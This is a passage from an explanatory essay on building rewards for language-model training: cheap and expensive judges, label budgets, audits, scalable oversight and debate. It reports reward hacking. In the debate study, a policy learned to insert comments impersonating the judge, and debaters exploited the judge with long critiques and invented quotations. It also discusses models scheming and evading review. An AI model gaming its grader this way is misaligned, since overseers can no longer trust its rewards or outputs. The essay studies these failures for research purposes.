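The correction can also make training worse, because ρ and *c* have to be estimated from a few noisy pairs, and a poor estimate adds more noise than it removes. Without safeguards, the correction increased the variance in most updates, sometimes more than a thousandfold. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it only when the correlation is distinguishable from zero and the corrected values vary less than the uncorrected ones. Otherwise they use only the expensive data.

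The correlation also depends on whether developers compare individual steps or whole attempts. On the robot arm, it was about 0.17 for steps but 0.6 for whole attempts, because the simulated arm grasped the cube earlier than the real one. With enough simulated data, a correlation of 0.17 removes 3% of the variance and one of 0.6 removes 36%.

One version of the method also divides a fixed budget between the two sources. The best number of cheap scores for each expensive one is

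√[(cost of an expensive score / cost of a cheap score) · ρ²/(1 − ρ²)]

but never less than one. If a doctor's score costs $3, a judge's costs a tenth of a cent and ρ is 0.8, the formula gives about 73. A budget of $300 would then pay for 97 doctors' scores and about 7,100 from the judge. The method recalculates this split in every round because the correlation changes with the policy.

Pairing should be easier with text than with robots, because a doctor and a judge can score the same explanation, while a real and a simulated arm soon diverge. But Liu and colleagues didn't test language models, and it is unknown how well judges' and doctors' scores correlate among answers to the same prompt. A judge that easily tells good answers to a simple question from bad answers to a hard one may still be poor at ranking eight similar explanations, and GRPO depends on that ranking.

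Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, come closer to language tasks. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options to find the best one. In their language experiment, the options were four prompts telling a model how to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Checking an answer against the known label used 500 units of the learner's budget, while asking a weak judge used 1. The total budget of 128,000 units allowed at most 256 label checks.

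Their algorithm queries the weak judge about a prompt until the random error in the judge's average is small. It then allows up to 128 more queries to the weak judge before an exact check, if they are expected to make the average noticeably more accurate. Regret, the measure of success, multiplies the cost of each query by how much less accurate the chosen prompt is than the best one. Average regret was 4,023 with this rule and 5,083 with exact checks alone. Without the extra queries it was 5,201, so the weak judge reduced regret only when the algorithm included the rule for continuing to query it.

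This is limited evidence about real judges. The weak judge improved with use because Lu and colleagues simulated its errors with a formula, and the algorithm had a valid limit on those errors. The task also had correct labels, and the learner chose among four fixed prompts, whereas a policy in training keeps changing. The method would suit decisions like choosing which of several saved versions of a policy to release. Neither this study nor the robot experiments tested whether a few expensive judgements can correct a cheap reward during training on open-ended language tasks.

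### Many rough labels or a few careful ones

The money for the 33 hours could also buy 100 assessments of 20 minutes each, or several thousand quick grades by medical students. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), using yes-or-no questions about language. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on weak labels from a much smaller model, then on correct labels. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. The table shows the best mixture at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

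| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, many weak labels are better, because the money buys too few correct ones to learn from. With a large budget, correct labels alone are best. In between, a mixture works better than either kind alone. The model first learns roughly what the task is from weak labels, and correct labels improve it further once more weak ones stop helping. With $257, the best mixture spent about half the money on each kind. With $1,025, 30% of the labels in the best mixture were weak, but they accounted for only 4% of the spending.

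Mallen and Belrose found that choosing carefully which questions to buy correct labels for helped only in this middle range. Picking the questions where the model was least certain after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, but didn't change it at higher budgets. Adding two weakly labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65.

The dollar limits depend on the models used and wouldn't apply to current ones. In a test on multiple-choice questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed fewer correct labels than the 8-billion one, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels. The budgets also exclude the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the model that produced the weak labels.

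These experiments used supervised training, in which the examples stay the same whatever the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to exploit a grader's consistent errors, so rough labels are probably less useful in a reward than they were in these experiments. Before buying thousands of grades from medical students, developers could have doctors regrade a hundred of them and look for a pattern in the students' errors.

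Quality can also vary from prompt to prompt. A system called RLAR chooses a scorer for each prompt, so a program can score answers to a request with exact requirements, while a judge with a rubric grades a medical explanation. If 60% of the prompts needed only a program, each of the others could get two and a half times as many judge calls for the same total. With GRPO, scorers can use different scales as long as all the answers in a group have the same scorer. But a wrong choice of scorer affects the whole group, so some of the expensive judgement should go to checking these choices.

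### Renewing labels and keeping some for audit

Labels describe the answers the policy was writing when the labels were collected. In the last section's made-up example, one answer in a thousand was a trick answer before training. If doctors had graded 100 answers at that point, they would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Once trick answers made up 9.9% of answers, a new batch of 100 would include about ten. A judge trained only on the first batch would probably have had no trick answers to learn from.

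Old measurements of a judge's reliability become misleading too. Suppose developers set c = 0.8 when the judge's correlation with doctors is 0.8 and the two sets of scores are equally spread out. If the correlation later falls to 0.4 and they keep the same c, 100 doctors' scores combined with the judge's are no more informative than the 100 alone. If it falls to zero, the combination is only as informative as 61 doctors' scores alone. This is why Liu and colleagues keep re-estimating the correlation, and why CARE retrains its classifiers after every round. It would therefore be unwise to use all 1,000 judgements before training starts.

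Some of the expensive labels should also go to an audit, which estimates how good the policy's current answers are. The audited answers have to be a random sample. Labels chosen by a method like CARE won't work, because such methods are designed to find prompts where the cheap reward is wrong. The judge also must not be trained on the audit labels, or the audit will overstate its accuracy. Once developers have acted on an audit, they can move its labels into the training data and collect new ones for the next audit.

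The number of labels an audit needs depends on how rare the faults it should find are, and hardly at all on the size of the run. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault, doctors need to grade about 100 answers if the fault affects 3% of them, and about 300 if it affects 1%. Three audits of 100 answers would take 30% of a budget of 1,000 labels, while three audits of 300 would take 9% of a budget of 10,000. These shares are an untested starting point based on simple probability. A fault that could seriously harm a patient justifies a larger audit, even if that leaves fewer labels for improving the reward.

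## What if careful human judges are also wrong?

An audit measures how far a reward function has drifted from doctors' judgement, not whether the doctors are right. If they share a mistake, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, more grading won't reveal it.

Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. Many of the tasks involved are what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a more capable one.

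Physics has recovered from many wrong judgements because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. In alignment, correction could come too late, because people might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous system.

### Errors that reviewers miss

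Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that training removes errors in the same proportions. These made-up figures are for 1,000 research reports:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
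| Errors that reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

The error rate seems to the reviewers to have fallen by 82%, but they miss only 18% fewer errors. The outcome is worse if a subtle error makes a report more convincing, because training then makes that error more common.

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to have other difficulties with AI-written research. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. These are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch.

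### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Someone has to combine the papers to estimate the probability that the model is safe in this respect. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

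Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the ten papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would be just as likely to produce these results as one that isn't scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9.2%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 9.1%.

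In this example the shared assumption is known. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in practice some links between papers will be unknown, because the same model wrote them, the same reviewers approved them, or they share a method whose flaw nobody has noticed. A reward for good safety assessments would have to come from people who can't see these links either.

### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train a model on tasks that people can't judge. One is to train it on a related task that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good new ones. The case for this rests on three conditions:

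1. Performance on the easier task reliably indicates performance on the real one.
2. This link still holds when the model moves from training to real use.
3. The performance itself also survives that move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, since developers can keep training the model on data from real use. The first is difficult because checking it means grading the real task, which nobody can do reliably. Developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to grade.

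Existing evidence suggests that transfer between two tasks depends on how they differ. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved results on harder problems of the same form with almost every training method, and GRPO worked best. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative, although a two-stage curriculum helped considerably. Predicting test results and designing tests differ in more than difficulty, so the first finding is only weak evidence that training would transfer between them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also questions whether the standard benchmarks, on which such methods do well, resemble the tasks that people can't supervise.

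In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike compares relying mainly on generalisation to "flying blind", since developers who no longer evaluate a system can't tell when the generalisation stops working. At the time, he argued for improving the evaluation instead.

### Splitting up the judgement

Recursive reward modelling trains models to help people evaluate answers. The assisted evaluations then serve as the reward for more capable models, which help people with harder evaluations. For example, a doctor might need to evaluate the claim from the first section that a herbal tea will lower a patient's blood pressure within a month. One assistant could search for clinical trials, and another could check whether each trial found what the answer claims. The doctor would then need to read only a few passages. People would also evaluate the assistants' work, with help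 where necessary.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, this leaves two problems. First, some of the smaller questions still need judgement, such as whether a trial on young athletes applies to an elderly patient. Splitting the task is useful only if people judge these questions better than the original one. Second, someone has to combine the answers. If three trials used the same faulty monitor, counting them as three independent results repeats the mistake in the ten-papers example. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this well.

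### A debate, step by step

In a debate, two models compete to convince a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge.) The steps are as follows, with a made-up question about how many two-digit numbers are multiples of 7:

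1. The policy, in a role called Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution: 98 divided by 7 is 14, so there are 14.
2. The same policy, in a role called Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique: the 14 multiples include 7 itself, which has only one digit.
3. A weaker judge, which training never changes, reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
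4. Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob's is the rest. If two of the eight votes accept it, Alice gets 0.25 and Bob gets 0.75.
5. The update trains the policy in both roles.

With the critique, the judge only has to check whether 7 has two digits, instead of searching the solution for a mistake.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train one model for comparison.

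| Reward | Highest accuracy in testing |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. With the judge alone, accuracy declined after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained such comments. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is probably more important than two points of accuracy on a task without an answer key, where developers can't see when to stop training.

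Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs his critiques became very long and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

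They give no price per judgement. Each answer needed eight judge calls, with or without debate. If a call cost, say, a tenth of a cent, judging an answer would cost 0.8 cents. Debate also requires a critique, which the policy, a larger model than the judge, writes after reasoning privately. Training with debate also took more steps, partly because only half of each batch taught the policy to solve problems.

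Developers may need only a single critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles without training the debaters, and found that further rounds made no measurable difference. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic helped the judge more than hearing only a defence of the answer, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but it had no effect in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Developers can test for both conditions when they have correct answers, but would have to assume them on a hard-to-supervise task.

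The theory of debate has a similar limit. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), researchers studying how to supervise stronger systems generally assume that there is some way to certify a correct solution. There is no such way to certify a safety assessment built from ten related papers.

### Human judges of a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study to use people as judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

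In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, when a single model argued for one statement and answered questions. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Model judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

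People who had read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two statements. The change still matters for training because, by the formula in the first section, a judge who is right less than half the time makes the policy worse, and one who is right 57.6% of the time can improve it. But the starting figure was low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The debaters also hadn't been trained with rewards for winning, and such training might make the one arguing for the false statement more persuasive.

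Each judgement required six turns from a large model and up to 600 words of reading. At 240 words a minute, the reading takes up to two and a half minutes per answer, or up to about 5,300 hours for the 128,000 answers in the earlier example. Human-judged debate is therefore a way to improve the slow human labels, but training would still need a score that is quick to compute.

### Is evaluation still easier than doing the work?

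Leike is optimistic because, he argues, checking work is easier than producing it, even far beyond mathematics. Sports fans can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and companies assess employees in much less time than the employees spend working. As long as this is true, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI that produces the work. He cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. If people can't evaluate a piece of work even with help, they can discard it, which wastes some good work but avoids rewarding bad work.

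His main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and four reviews take about 12. Yet two committees that considered the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) interpret such trials quite differently, stressing that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Combined with the 77% agreement rate, this implies that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees that accepted 23% at random would agree 65% of the time, so 77% is better than chance, but not by much. The agreement rate also doesn't reveal errors that both committees share.

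Kirgis and colleagues therefore used judges who knew the subject unusually well. They took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

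The agents also had a model review their drafts. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the authors later found. This seems to support Leike, since a model that is better at judging research than at doing it could provide a reward. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents made little use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats where they needed new experiments.

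This evidence is early, since it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. It also concerns a different danger from the one Bowkis and colleagues describe. The reviewers were confident in their verdicts, so careful judges could see these failures, though it took days of expert time. The harder case would be a paper that the same reviewers wrongly accepted.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. He suspects that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels. But he thinks developers can make a lot of progress without solving this problem. They only need to build an automated researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read, rather than align a superhuman system directly. Much of that work has measurable goals, and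 for the rest they could write a rubric and revise it whenever a model learns to exploit it. If a model is bad at judging which ideas are promising, it can try many of them and replicate the most interesting results.

A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that people can't isolate the judgement in research and check it separately. An agent writing ordinary code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can recheck every such choice. Human scientists catch such errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so having them replicate a result would protect against bad luck in an experiment, but much less against a shared error of judgement. In a 2022 essay, Leike himself warned that evaluation may be much harder when a system has deliberately hidden a flaw, or when reviewers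 can't test the work in the real world. If they can't safely run a program, for example, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.
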